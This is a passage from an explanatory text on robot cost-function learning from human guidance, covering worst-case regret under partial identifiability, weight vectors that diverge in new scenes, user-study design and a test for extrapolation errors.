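Some ambiguity in the cost function can be left unresolved. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out that how much it matters depends on whether the robot will imitate behaviour, plan in a new environment or report the cost function itself. They propose measuring each action's loss under the worst weights that still fit the guidance, then choosing the action with the smallest such loss.

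In the test scene above, suppose the robot knows the first two weights but knows only that the weight on closeness to people is between 0 and 5. The short detour could have a regret of up to 8, the straight path up to 3 and the long detour up to 2. The robot should take the long detour because its worst-case regret is lowest, even though the robot still does not know whether the person minds it being close. If a worst-case regret of 2 is too high, the robot needs more guidance.

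### Weights that agreed in two scenes and diverged in two others

A limited test can make a wrong cost function look right. Jeon and colleagues taught a robot arm with a designer's weights, an improvement and a comparison. The designer wrongly gave all three features a weight of 0.55, yet with these weights the arm moved in both training scenes exactly as it would have with the true ones.

Out of 1,371 candidate weight vectors, the robot kept every one that produced the right trajectories in both scenes. In two new scenes, some of these candidates produced the right trajectory, but others produced trajectories that passed too close to the person or lost too much efficiency by staying near the table.

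The person then improved an inefficient motion that stayed too close to the table, which ruled out one of the bad trajectories in the new scenes. In the comparison, they chose the motion in which efficiency took priority over distance from the table, which ruled out the remaining bad ones.

Several candidate weight vectors remained, so the robot had not identified the weights. It had only removed the disagreements that mattered in these scenes, and a fifth scene could have revealed another. The method is useful because the robot can look for such disagreements itself, by planning with several of the remaining weight vectors in a new scene, before anyone knows which plan is right.

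### Assigned preferences and real ones

With a simulated person, the tester knows the true weights. With real people, there are two imperfect options.

The experimenter can assign participants a preference. Losey and colleagues did this because each participant might have wanted something different, and the researchers had no way to measure it. They chose the true weights and showed participants the resulting trajectory. This makes regret easy to calculate, but the participants are then copying a motion they have just seen. The study tests whether people can communicate a known path to the robot, which is easier than working out what they want while the arm is moving. The path also comes from the robot's own features, so those features are sufficient by design to describe it.

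Letting people follow their own preferences avoids these problems, but the experimenter then has no known true cost function to compare with the learned one. The experimenter can instead ask for ratings or count how often people keep correcting the robot, though someone may stop correcting because they are satisfied or because they have given up.

A compromise is to let participants teach the robot their own preferences and then choose between motions in new scenes, without telling them which one the robot learned. The alternatives should include the robot's original plan and a plan based on another participant's weights. If a participant likes the other participant's plan just as much, the robot has learned something most people want but little about that participant. Repeating some pairs shows how consistent people are, which limits how well any robot could do. These choices test the motion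 without anyone having to know the weights. A good study would use assigned preferences to find out where learning goes wrong and participants' own preferences to find out whether those errors matter to them.

### A test for extrapolation errors

When a robot learns from corrections, the tester also needs to know whether a wrong weight came from the person or from the robot's guess about the rest of the path. The following test uses an assigned preference and a suspected bystander, which is an object that the correction was not about but that the extrapolated path might pass. The bystander here is the mug from the seven-waypoint example.

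The tester first teaches three robots with the same corrections. The first robot extrapolates from them as usual. The second receives the whole intended trajectory. In simulation the tester already knows this trajectory, and in a user study a participant can supply it by leading the arm along it after each correction. The third extrapolates as usual, but in a copy of the scene without the mug. The corrections should come from a recording, because people would otherwise react to each robot's new plan and correct each robot differently.

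Then compare their plans in scenes that nobody used for teaching or for choosing the norm:

| Test scene | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The laptop in a new place, no mug | Whether the robot learned about the laptop or only about one path |
| The mug on the direct path, no laptop | Whether the robot knows to avoid the mug |
| The middle blocked, the mug on one side | A mug weight that is only slightly wrong |
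| The laptop on one side, the mug on the other | Whether the two weights have the right ratio |

The third scene is needed because a wrong weight on the mug can be hard to see. Under the velocity norm, each correction lowered the mug's weight by 0.2, so after two corrections it is −0.4. With the smoothness weight fixed at 1 and nothing else on the table, the robot detours past the mug only if the mug's weight is below −1. At −0.4 the robot goes straight, and its path doesn't reveal the error.

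If the middle is blocked, the arm has to swing out by 1.5 on one side or the other. Passing close to the mug adds only 0.25 to the squared velocity and brings two waypoints near it, so the robot will choose that side if its learned weight on closeness to the mug is below −0.125. After two corrections, the learned cost is 1.7 for the path by the mug and 2.25 for the best path on the other side, so the robot passes by the mug. Under the person's true weights of (0.2, 2, 1), these paths cost 2.5 and 0.45, which gives a regret of 2.05.

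All three robots should use the same planner and the same starting paths, because a robot whose planner is stuck at a local optimum can look like one with bad weights. Jeon and colleagues reduced this problem for their arm by pooling the trajectories the planner had found under all the candidate weights and choosing the lowest-cost trajectory for each candidate.

If only the first robot is drawn to the mug, the extrapolation is the cause, and the designer should narrow the spread or ask the person to confirm the extrapolated path. If both robots are drawn to it, the intended trajectory itself passed near the mug, and a better norm will not help. The person has to teach the robot about the mug separately, in a scene where avoiding the laptop does not bring the cup closer to the mug.
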